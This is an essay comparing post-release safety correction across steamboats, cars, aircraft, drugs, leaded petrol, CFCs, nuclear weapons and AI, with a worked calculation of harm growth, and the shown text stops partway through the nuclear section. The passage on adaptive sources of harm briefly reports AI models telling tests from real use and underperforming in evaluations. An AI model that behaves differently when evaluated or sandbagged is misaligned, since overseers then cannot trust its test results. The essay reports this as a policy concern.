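# Can a technology be made safe after it is released? Nuclear, internet and AI compared

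## The question and what correction after release requires

Societies have usually made technologies safer after putting them to use. Engineers, courts and regulators improved cars, aircraft, medicines and computer networks over decades, often because injuries had revealed faults. Governments are now asking whether artificial intelligence (AI) can be made safer in the same way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench rules that do not work if they act early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

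One side expects AI to follow the course of earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to spread over decades, because firms and institutions change their habits slowly, and they think nobody can establish most of its risks before deployment. They therefore want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity of a society or system to withstand harm, recover and adapt. Their precedent in the institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026) is the internet worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Worms did billions of dollars of damage, and the remedy was better software, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restrictions on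 who could own a computer. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reasons similarly about its own products. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* treats progress in AI as continuous, so that developers learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI calls its practice of releasing systems in steps iterative deployment.

The other side thinks that cars and browsers are poor precedents, because the worst harms from AI would fall on everyone and might leave no chance to correct them. They point to nuclear weapons and the internet as evidence that societies underestimate shared dangers until those dangers are hard to remove. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI is changing the labour market slowly, but thinks that its abilities can surprise even its developers and that governments may have to keep some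 systems off the market. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) warn in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that by the time anyone properly understands what AI systems do in the world, it may be too late to intervene effectively. People also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, says that OpenAI's plan rests on unproven assumptions and that OpenAI should take responsibility for proving them. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's post leaned towards release unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

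### Terms

*Iterative harm-reduction* means releasing a technology, observing the harm it does, and reducing that harm through successive repairs and rules. For example, a software firm releases a browser, learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and sends users a patch.

*Anticipatory control* means restricting or testing a technology before release because of harm that people expect but have not yet observed. For example, OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious uses.

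A *collective danger* affects people who did not choose it, and no single user or firm can remove it. For example, a household that gives up its car still breathes exhaust from other people's cars.

Real policies combine the first two. The legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, whose scheme Narayanan and Kapoor adopt, class risk analysis and precaution as measures taken before harm occurs, and liability and resilience as measures taken after it. But a town hires firefighters before there is a fire, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that resilience likewise includes a good deal of preparation.

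The choice between acting early and acting late is known as the Collingridge dilemma. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes the first half of David Collingridge's formulation, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". The second half is that by the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, and he wanted rules that adapt as evidence comes in.

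"Release" is a less clear line than these definitions suggest, because harm can begin before there is a product to correct. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model, built for long tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It saw the episode as support for iterative deployment. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

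### Conditions for correction after release

Iterative harm-reduction works when the following hold:

1. Society survives each failure.
2. Someone sees the harm soon.
3. Investigators can trace the harm to its cause.
4. A repair exists, and it reaches the installed base (the units already in use).
5. Someone has both the power and the incentive to make the repair.
6. Use does not grow faster than correction.
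7. The source of the harm does not adapt to the repair or hide.

Survival here means survival of the people and institutions that do the correcting. An air crash kills passengers, but it leaves wreckage, investigators and an industry that wants to keep flying. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, similarly argued that a society can react to difficulties it can overcome but needs to anticipate those from which it could not recover. Aaron Wildavsky later became the best-known defender of learning by error, yet he accepted, according to the publisher's summary of his *Searching for Safety*, that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI also undertakes to operate as if the risks of very advanced AI were existential, and to change its deployment plans significantly if the balance of benefit and danger shifts. There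 is little dispute, then, that learning by error has a limit, but people disagree about whether AI comes near it.

Detecting problems quickly matters because a remedy can become less effective while evidence accumulates. Kolt and colleagues compare AI with an epidemic, in which border closures help most early on, when officials know least, and may do little once the infection has spread. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) therefore calls for continuous monitoring of how AI affects society, rather than relying only on a one-time certificate.

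Detecting a harm is of limited use if nobody can identify its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor note that when a vehicle fails, investigators can usually attribute the injury to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. By contrast, attributing harm to social media is extremely hard, and researchers still disagree about its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, which is a sizeable concession, since they favour correction after release. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) goes further, arguing that some harms arise from interactions, such as those between a model and a market, with no faulty component to find.

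A repair must then reach the machines, and for AI this largely depends on how the developer released the model. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can roll out a fix to every user. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, anyone can keep a copy. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer can neither recall those copies nor guarantee that their owners will install an update. Websites can delete the file, which deters casual misusers, but a motivated person can find another copy. Even a model that the company runs itself is awkward to change once hospitals or banks rely on it.

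Those with the power to correct a technology often have little incentive to do so. Bengio and colleagues observe that private firms have less reason to spend on safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A firm that delays a release for more tests may also lose customers to one that does not. Nobody pays for a harm that nobody can trace, so the conditions are not independent of one another. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the problem as old and solvable. Owners of American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats and mines all once pushed the costs of poor safety onto others, and in their account the race to the bottom ended once regulation made the owners bear those costs.

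That remedy assumes that a regulator can act. Kapoor and Narayanan admit in their 2026 essay that the United States government is not well known for the patient work of passing laws, funding defences and coordinating agencies that resilience requires. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes how institutions that cannot learn and respond together fall back on prevention, even where prevention cannot remove all the risk.

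The speed of correction matters less than whether it keeps up with the growth in a technology's use. Bengio and colleagues write that major legislation typically takes years, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. An institution can therefore get better at its job and still fall behind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point against readers who take comfort from aviation and medicine. Past adaptation shows that institutions can improve, but not that they will improve enough in a new case. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that regulators could act too late if adoption were very rapid, but in 2025 they had seen no example of such rapid adoption in consequential tasks.

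Finally, companies and criminals can change their behaviour in response to inspection, whereas a cracked engine part cannot. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* describes firms that reorganise around a new rule and move the risk elsewhere. Unusually, an AI product may itself behave differently under inspection. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, and experimenters have observed models underperforming in evaluations. Narayanan and Kapoor classify deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, and note that defenders can examine the internals of the system they are checking. The value of that advantage is uncertain, since researchers still cannot reliably explain why a model produces a given output.

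Anticipatory control has its own requirements, so the absence of a condition for correction after release is not enough to justify it. Somebody must foresee the harm, the tests must predict behaviour in use, and the authorities must be able to enforce the restriction. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models, so a regulator who relied on those benchmarks would have passed them.

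### A worked example

Delay and growth combine in a way that a small calculation makes clear. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

Suppose that a product has N users on the day of release and that the number grows continuously at rate g, so that after t years it has N × e^(gt) users. Each user suffers on average h harms a year. The product then does harm at a rate of h × N × e^(gt) a year. Let L be the lag in years between release and a working repair; it includes the detection lag (the time until someone able to act recognises the harm) and the time that people then need to find the cause and fix it. Adding up the harm from release to repair gives:

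h × N × (e^(gL) − 1)/g

Take one million users and a yearly harm of 1 in 100,000 per user, which makes 10 harms a year at the start. For a product whose use doubles every year, g is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. For one whose use doubles every six months, g is about 1.39. The total harm before correction is then:

| Lag before repair | No growth | Use doubles yearly | Use doubles every six months |
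|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 14 | 22 |
| 2 years | 20 | 43 | 108 |
| 3 years | 30 | 101 | 454 |
| 4 years | 40 | 216 | 1,839 |

With a three-year lag, the product causes about 101 harms if use doubles every year and about 454 if use doubles every six months, although the danger to each user is the same. Cutting the lag to two years prevents 10 harms if use is constant and 346 if it doubles every six months.

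The formula assumes that the repair reaches everybody at once. Suppose it reaches only 90% of users. After three years of doubling every six months, the product has 64 million users. The 6.4 million without the repair suffer 64 harms a year, more than six times the rate on the day of release.

Counting the people who have tried a product can also give a misleading N, because harm depends more on how much they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Counting users would overstate exposure in that case. It can understate exposure if people begin to trust the product with more serious tasks, because h then rises along with N.

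A more serious omission is that the formula only adds up harms that people can count and then stop. It has no term for an event that leaves nobody to make the repair. If a technology had a constant 1% chance each year of causing such an event, independent of earlier years, the chance of getting through 50 years would be 0.99^50, or about 0.61. The chance of the event happening within that period would therefore be about 39%. The same arithmetic holds for 50 releases that each carry a 1% risk. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that small increases in risk from models with published weights can add up to a substantial one.

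Learning can reduce the total risk if people can learn from something short of the disaster itself, such as near misses (events that could have caused a disaster but did not). If near misses taught people enough to halve the yearly risk after each decade, the 50-year risk would fall from 39% to about 18%. Most of the remaining risk would come from the first ten years, before the first reduction.

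The 1% is not an estimate of the danger from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject all such estimates, arguing that forecasters have neither a class of similar past events nor a precise model to base them on. They also distinguish risks that build up over time from uncertainty about a fixed fact. The chance of nuclear war depends largely on how events turn out, so each year adds a new risk. Early in 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of striking the Earth in 2032, but that figure reflected uncertainty about its orbit, which further measurement resolved. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the risk of a catastrophe from AI that acts against its makers' intentions to be like the asteroid's, and the true risk may be zero. If 1% is the chance that a danger exists at all, 50 years of exposure cannot raise it to 39%.

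## Cars, aircraft, medicines and leaded petrol

### Steamboats

Frequent boiler explosions on American steamboats in the early nineteenth century led to the first federal safety law in the United States. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a history of the early legislation, puts the deaths between 1816 and 1852 in the thousands. Owners opposed regulation, people disagreed about why boilers burst, and members of Congress were unsure whether the Constitution let them interfere with private property. Cities could do little alone. Charleston ordered inspections after a steamer sank with 95 of its passengers in 1837, but boats moved constantly between jurisdictions, as a Department of Defense history of marine safety points out.

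In 1838 the U.S. Congress provided for steamboat inspectors who had no financial interest in making engines or boilers. Stein (1992), in *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*, calls the rules loosely worded, and accidents continued. According to the encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress passed a tougher law. The new law set standards for boiler construction, safety valves and operating pressures, and barred officials from giving papers to any passenger steamer that did not comply.

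The second law seems to have worked, but it may not deserve most of the credit for making boilers safer. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of explosions and river traffic, found that the 1852 act sharply reduced explosions at first and that the 1838 act did not. It also found that boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning. Federal research into boilers may have done more than federal rules. Anyone who cites a falling accident rate as evidence for regulation faces the same difficulty, which is easiest to study in cars because the figures are much better.

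### Cars

FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), the US Federal Highway Administration's national series, gives these figures for selected years:

| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 55 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1941 | 334 | 38,142 | 11.43 |
| 1966 | 926 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1990 | 2,144 | 44,599 | 2.08 |
| 2014 | 3,026 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
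| 2021 | 3,132 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 3,294 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, estimates a rate of 1.10 for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports the agency's estimate for the first half of 2026 as 1.02, down from 1.05 a year earlier.

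A mile of driving in 2024 was about 95% less likely to kill someone than a mile in 1921. But this improvement did not reduce the number of deaths for half a century, because driving grew faster than it became safer. Between 1921 and 1966, deaths per mile fell by 77%, but the distance driven grew almost seventeenfold, so annual deaths nearly quadrupled.

For most of that time, safety campaigns concentrated on the driver. Carmakers and officials called for better training and stricter policing, on the theory that careful people do not crash. A few researchers, notably Hugh DeHaven at Cornell, instead studied what injured the occupants once a crash had begun. They found that much of the harm came from a "second collision", in which the body hit the steering column, the dashboard or the road outside. Designers could reduce this harm even if drivers never improved.

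The lawyer Ralph Nader brought this idea to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which attacked the Chevrolet Corvair and the industry that built it. According to ABC 17 News, he also criticised the government for standards so lax that drivers had to be perfect to avoid an accident. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act the next year, and the first federal standards took effect in 1968. The IIHS, an insurer-funded research body, later crashed a 1959 Chevrolet Bel Air and a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu to show what half a century of redesign had achieved. The older car's passenger compartment collapsed and its driver would have died, while the driver of the newer car would probably have walked away.

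The national death rate alone cannot show how much the redesign contributed to the fall in deaths, because it fell at almost the same pace before and after the act, by about 3.2% a year between 1921 and 1966 and about 3.3% a year between 1966 and 2014. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety*, separated the effect of safer vehicles and greater belt use from that of other factors. He found that the death rate per mile for occupants of cars and light trucks fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Safer vehicles and greater belt use cut the risk to 44% of its original level, and everything else cut it to 43%. Multiplying the two gives about 19% of the original risk, which matches the 81% fall.

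"Everything else" includes better roads, drink-driving laws, trauma medicine and changes in who drives. Most of its effect came between 1965 and 1975, when the large postwar generation grew out of its most dangerous driving years and many interstate highways opened. Vehicle technology had little effect in that decade because millions of older cars were still on the road. From 1983 to 2012, vehicle technology had the larger effect. Its index fell from 87 to 44, while the index for everything else fell only from 51 to 43. The steady decline in the national rate therefore combines at least two different processes, with vehicle redesign taking over as the effect of the other changes weakened.

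Kahane's estimate for each device rests on comparisons between cars built just before and just after a model received it. He then works backwards from actual deaths. Imagine 1,000 unbelted drivers who die in frontal collisions in cars with 1960 equipment. Steering columns that absorb energy would have saved 12.1% of them, leaving 879 deaths. Belts would have saved 42% of those, leaving 510, and air bags another 25.3%, leaving 381. By this method air bags receive credit for 129 lives. Had Kahane counted them first, and had their percentage effect been the same, they would have received credit for 253. The total would still be 619. His division of the credit is therefore partly a convention:

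| Technology | Lives saved, 1960–2012 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 | 54% |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 79,989 | 13% |
| Frontal air bags | 42,856 | 7% |
| Stronger door locks | 42,135 | 7% |
| Safer instrument panels and head padding | 34,477 | 6% |
| Side protection and side air bags | 32,288 | 5% |
| All others | 52,041 | 8% |

Kahane calls one step of the method a leap of faith, because nobody can identify the people a seat belt saved. He also concedes that if deaths had kept climbing, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, which would have saved some of the same lives.

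Seat belts also show how long a repair can go unused. The federal government required them in new cars from 1968, but most people did not wear them. New York passed the first state law requiring drivers to wear them in 1984, and other states followed. Kahane's estimate of lives saved by all vehicle technologies rose from 4,835 in 1984 to more than 11,000 in 1988. The increase came from people starting to use belts that had been in their cars for years, not from a new invention. Devices that work without the driver's help are delayed instead by the time it takes to replace older cars. By 2012, every new car had electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, but only about a fifth of the cars on the road had it.

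It is also uncertain how to divide the credit between regulators and manufacturers. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the agency's standards with saving more than 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019, with benefits of $17.3 trillion against costs of about $1 trillion. But the study behind those figures, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), attributes 37% of the benefits to equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily, which still leaves most of the gain to the rules. However, the study is the agency's assessment of its own work, and it assumes that the standards did not change how people drove. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people in safer cars drove more dangerously and cancelled the gain, partly at the expense of pedestrians. Alma Cohen and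 Liran Einav found no such effect in their 2003 study of seat-belt laws.

Peltzman's worry about pedestrians does point to a limit in the safety record. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists account for fewer than 3,000 of the 613,501 lives saved in Kahane's total. His model covers only certain devices, so it leaves out some of what helped them, but the imbalance is not surprising. Car buyers will pay to protect themselves and their children, but the people a car might hit have no part in the purchase.

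Safety does not keep improving by itself, either. The American road death rate was higher in 2024 than ten years earlier. Potter reports that NHTSA has just delayed its rule requiring automatic emergency braking on new cars by two years. The agency expects the rule to prevent 362 deaths once fully in force.

### Aircraft

Aviation offers the best case for learning from failure, and the Comet is its most famous example. In May 1952 the Comet, built by the British firm de Havilland, became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline, BOAC, stopped flying its Comets while a committee considered possible causes. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause and ordered about 50 modifications to address fire and other possibilities. The Comets returned to service on 23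 March, before anyone knew why the one near Elba had crashed. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up south of Naples, killing all 21 people aboard.

BOAC grounded the fleet again, and the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. The Royal Navy searched the seabed off Elba with underwater television cameras and raised most of the first aircraft. Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough fixed the pieces to a frame in their original positions to find where the break had started. Italian pathologists had found lung injuries that suggested a sudden loss of cabin pressure.

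The investigators suspected metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads that are each too small to break the part. A pressurised cabin swells slightly on every climb and relaxes on every descent. To repeat this thousands of times, they put the fuselage of another Comet in a large tank, filled the tank and the cabin with water, and pumped the cabin pressure up and down. They used water because compressed air would make a failing cabin burst like a bomb, destroying the evidence. Water barely compresses, so the cabin would only split and leak, leaving the crack for inspection.

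The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, real and simulated. The crack had begun at the corner of an opening in the cabin wall, where the stress was much higher than the designers had calculated. Searchers then recovered a piece of the Elba aircraft's roof that had fatigue damage at the corner of a similar opening. That aircraft had made fewer than 1,300 pressurised flights.

De Havilland tested a section of cabin before release, and the metal lasted more than 15,000 cycles of pressure before it failed. But its engineers had earlier loaded the same section to about twice the normal pressure to prove its strength. The overload had stretched the metal around the corners, which made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the passenger aircraft. The test therefore overstated how long the cabins would last, and it took two crashes and a better test to expose the error.

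A public inquiry under Lord Cohen published the findings in 1955, and rival manufacturers could read them. De Havilland redesigned the openings and thickened the skin. The resulting Comet 4 carried passengers across the Atlantic in 1958, shortly before Boeing took most of the market.

The investigation succeeded because an authority could stop every Comet from flying, wreckage existed, and the state was willing to spend heavily to find the cause. BOAC resumed flights in March 1954 before anyone knew the cause, and 21 people died as a result. Something similar happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down, killing 189 people. This time the authorities had a good idea of the cause within weeks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing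 worked on new software, although the FAA's own analysts had estimated that the unrepaired fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157 people.

The aviation industry learns from more than crashes. International rules dating from 1951 make preventing accidents the sole purpose of an accident investigation, and investigators do not apportion blame. In 1975 the US Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation so that investigators could criticise the regulator as freely as they could criticise an airline.

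Near misses needed a separate reporting system, because the people who know about them have reason to keep quiet. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 aboard. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's. In 1976 the FAA therefore set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System and asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run it. NASA removes names from the reports and circulates the lessons. The FAA waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days. The system has since received more than two million reports.

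According to the Aviation Safety Network, commercial flights had more than six fatal accidents per million in 1970 and about 0.5 per million in 2019. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. As with cars, several things improved together, including engines, radar, weather forecasts and training, and nobody has isolated how much of the gain came from investigation and reporting. The industry also had an unusually strong incentive to learn, because air crashes are widely reported and frightened passengers avoid the airline involved.

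### Medicines

Drug regulation began by correcting problems after medicines were released, and later came to control medicines before release. In 1937 the Massengill company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used in antifreeze. The company checked the liquid's taste, appearance and smell but did not test whether it was toxic, since no law required it to. The liquid killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

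The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out almost all its inspectors and recovered most of the supply. It had the authority to seize the product only because the label was false. An "elixir" by definition contained alcohol, and this one did not. If Massengill had called it a solution, the FDA could not have legally seized it. In 1938 Congress required manufacturers to give the agency evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

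That law was in force when the German firm Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea, and it damaged embryos when taken during a few weeks of early pregnancy. Around 10,000 children were born with missing or shortened limbs and other injuries before Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently warned of the danger in 1961. The warnings took four years even though such injuries were otherwise rare and striking enough to be easy to notice.

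In the United States, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate. She had seen reports of nerve damage in adults but did not know about the birth defects, so the requirement to test first protected Americans from a harm that no one had predicted. But the manufacturer had already given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors in the name of research, and the FDA later counted 17 affected births. Under the 1938 law, a drug could go on sale if the FDA failed to object in time. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring manufacturers to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and to get the FDA's approval before selling it.

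Both laws followed disasters, and they repaired the system for introducing drugs, since no change to a product could help the people it had already injured. The new system still relied on trial and error but moved much of it into clinical trials, where researchers give a drug to a few dozen volunteers, then to hundreds of patients and then to thousands, and stop if the results are bad.

Trials of that size still miss rare harms. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000. In a trial with 3,000 patients, the chance of seeing no such death is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74%. If ten million people later take the drug, it will kill about 1,000 of them. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of suspected harm after approval, but these reports work poorly when the harm looks like an ordinary illness. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999 and increased the risk of heart attacks. A doctor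 whose elderly patient had a heart attack had no particular reason to suspect the painkiller. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a controlled trial showed the increased risk.

The strongest objection to the system is that delaying good drugs also kills patients. Peltzman, who later criticised car regulation, estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and had done patients more harm than good. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, documented a "drug lag" in which British patients received useful medicines years before Americans. Officials have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one, because the victims of a bad drug can be identified and can sue, while nobody can identify the people who would have lived if a good drug had arrived sooner. However, the law cannot explain the whole decline in new drugs, because drug discovery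 also slowed in Britain in the 1960s, though less steeply. Practolol, a heart medicine that Wardell thought could save thousands of American lives, later caused severe eye damage in some British patients.

The objection nevertheless led to rules for faster approval. AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and in 1992 the agency began to approve some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, with further trials to follow. That year Congress also let it charge manufacturers fees so that it could hire more reviewers and meet deadlines. However, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

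### Leaded petrol

Cars, aircraft and medicines all became safer once somebody had connected an injury to a product. With leaded petrol, people made the connection early, but sales went ahead. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol prevented knocking, the premature burning of fuel that damages engines. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison, and a US Public Health Service official warned about the additive in 1922, but leaded petrol went on sale in 1923.

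The first deaths from leaded petrol were among the people who made it. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey became delirious and died, and dozens more fell ill. Other workers died at plants in Ohio and at DuPont's works in New Jersey. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust was the greater danger, because it would poison the public so gradually that nobody would notice until leaded petrol was nearly universal.

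The manufacturer, the Ethyl Corporation, suspended sales in 1925, and the Surgeon General called a conference and then appointed a committee. The committee, which had about seven months, examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. It found no clear cases of lead poisoning from the petrol and concluded in January 1926 that there was no good reason for a ban. It added that slower effects might appear after longer use and urged the government to pay for continuing research, but Congress never provided the money.

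The industry paid for the research instead. For about four decades, most of the important research on lead in the human body was led by Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, who ran an industry-funded laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. He argued that lead occurs naturally in people, that the body excretes it, and that it does no harm below a threshold that ordinary people never reach. He promised that the industry would give up the additive if anybody proved it dangerous to the public, but he controlled most of the means of proving it.

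Kehoe's evidence had a basic flaw. To find the natural level of lead in people, he tested villagers in Mexico who lived far from traffic, but they had plenty of lead in their bodies too because they ate from lead-glazed pottery. Populations without artificial exposure were by then hard to find, so high levels looked normal. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had learned to measure tiny traces of lead to date the Earth, published evidence that people in industrial countries carried about 100 times the natural amount. He soon lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

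Leaded petrol began to decline partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers began fitting in 1975 to meet limits on other pollutants, so the new cars needed unleaded fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency also ordered reductions on health grounds, and Ethyl, a maker of lead additives, sued. In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk of harm without waiting for proof of harm. Later evidence from a national health survey showed that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in leaded petrol sales. In 1979 Herbert Needleman found that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored lower on intelligence tests, although they had no symptoms of poisoning.

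The United States ended the sale of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, but producers went on selling the additive in poorer countries. In 2010 Innospec, the last big manufacturer, pleaded guilty to bribing Iraqi officials and admitted bribing Indonesian officials to keep their governments buying it. In July 2021, 98 years after the first sale, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. Some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

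Estimates of the damage are large and uncertain. Michael McFarland and colleagues calculated in 2022 that lead, mostly from petrol, had cost Americans alive in 2015 about 824 million IQ points, or between two and three points each. They combined blood surveys with records of petrol use and applied a relationship between lead and IQ from other studies, so an error in that relationship would also affect the total. The United Nations Environment Programme says that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year, a figure from a 2011 study that extrapolated from a few countries to the whole world. Researchers can estimate these deaths only by comparing populations, because death certificates don't list leaded petrol as a cause.

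This invisibility, more than the size of the harm, distinguishes lead from a car crash. The industry had seen its own workers die, and it improved conditions inside its plants. Outside the plants, the danger came from all companies' leaded petrol combined, so a company that gave up the additive alone would have lost sales without making the air noticeably cleaner.

### Ozone-depleting gases

Midgley also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which made homes safer by replacing poisonous and flammable gases in refrigerators around 1930. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. The danger was at least as widely shared as that of lead, yet governments agreed on a treaty just 13 years later.

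They did so with incomplete evidence. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978 because of the prediction. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, far worse than the models had forecast, but researchers were still arguing about its cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The treaty combined anticipatory control with successive correction. At first it required only a cut of about half in the main CFCs, but it also required regular scientific reviews. Governments tightened the limits as the evidence grew stronger, and rich countries ended almost all production in 1996.

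Several features made agreement easier than it had been for lead. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, could expect to profit from substitutes once its competitors had to switch too. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to change their equipment. Independent scientists could check compliance by measuring the atmosphere. When emissions of one banned gas rose unexpectedly after 2012, monitoring stations traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted.

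Although the treaty succeeded, the ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades. In 2022, the treaty's scientific advisory panel estimated that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066.

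## Nuclear weapons since 1939

Governments agreed to limit CFCs 13 years after two chemists predicted the damage. Warnings about nuclear weapons came before anyone had built one, and several came from people who were helping to build them.

### Before the first explosion

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Early in 1939, after German chemists split the uranium atom, he asked physicists abroad not to publish measurements that would show whether a chain reaction was possible. A team in Paris published theirs anyway. That summer Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan* traces the Manhattan Project, the wartime American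 bomb programme, back to that letter. Germany turned out to be far from building a bomb. In 1945 Szilard took a memorandum about a future arms race to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, but failed to persuade him.

In 1942 Edward Teller, who later helped to create the hydrogen bomb, suggested that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nuclei in the air, and that the heat from this fusion might ignite the surrounding air until the reaction spread across the world. He took the worry to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division (Scientific American, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Bethe soon concluded that it could not happen. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run any chance of ending mankind (Inside Science, *The Fear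 of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

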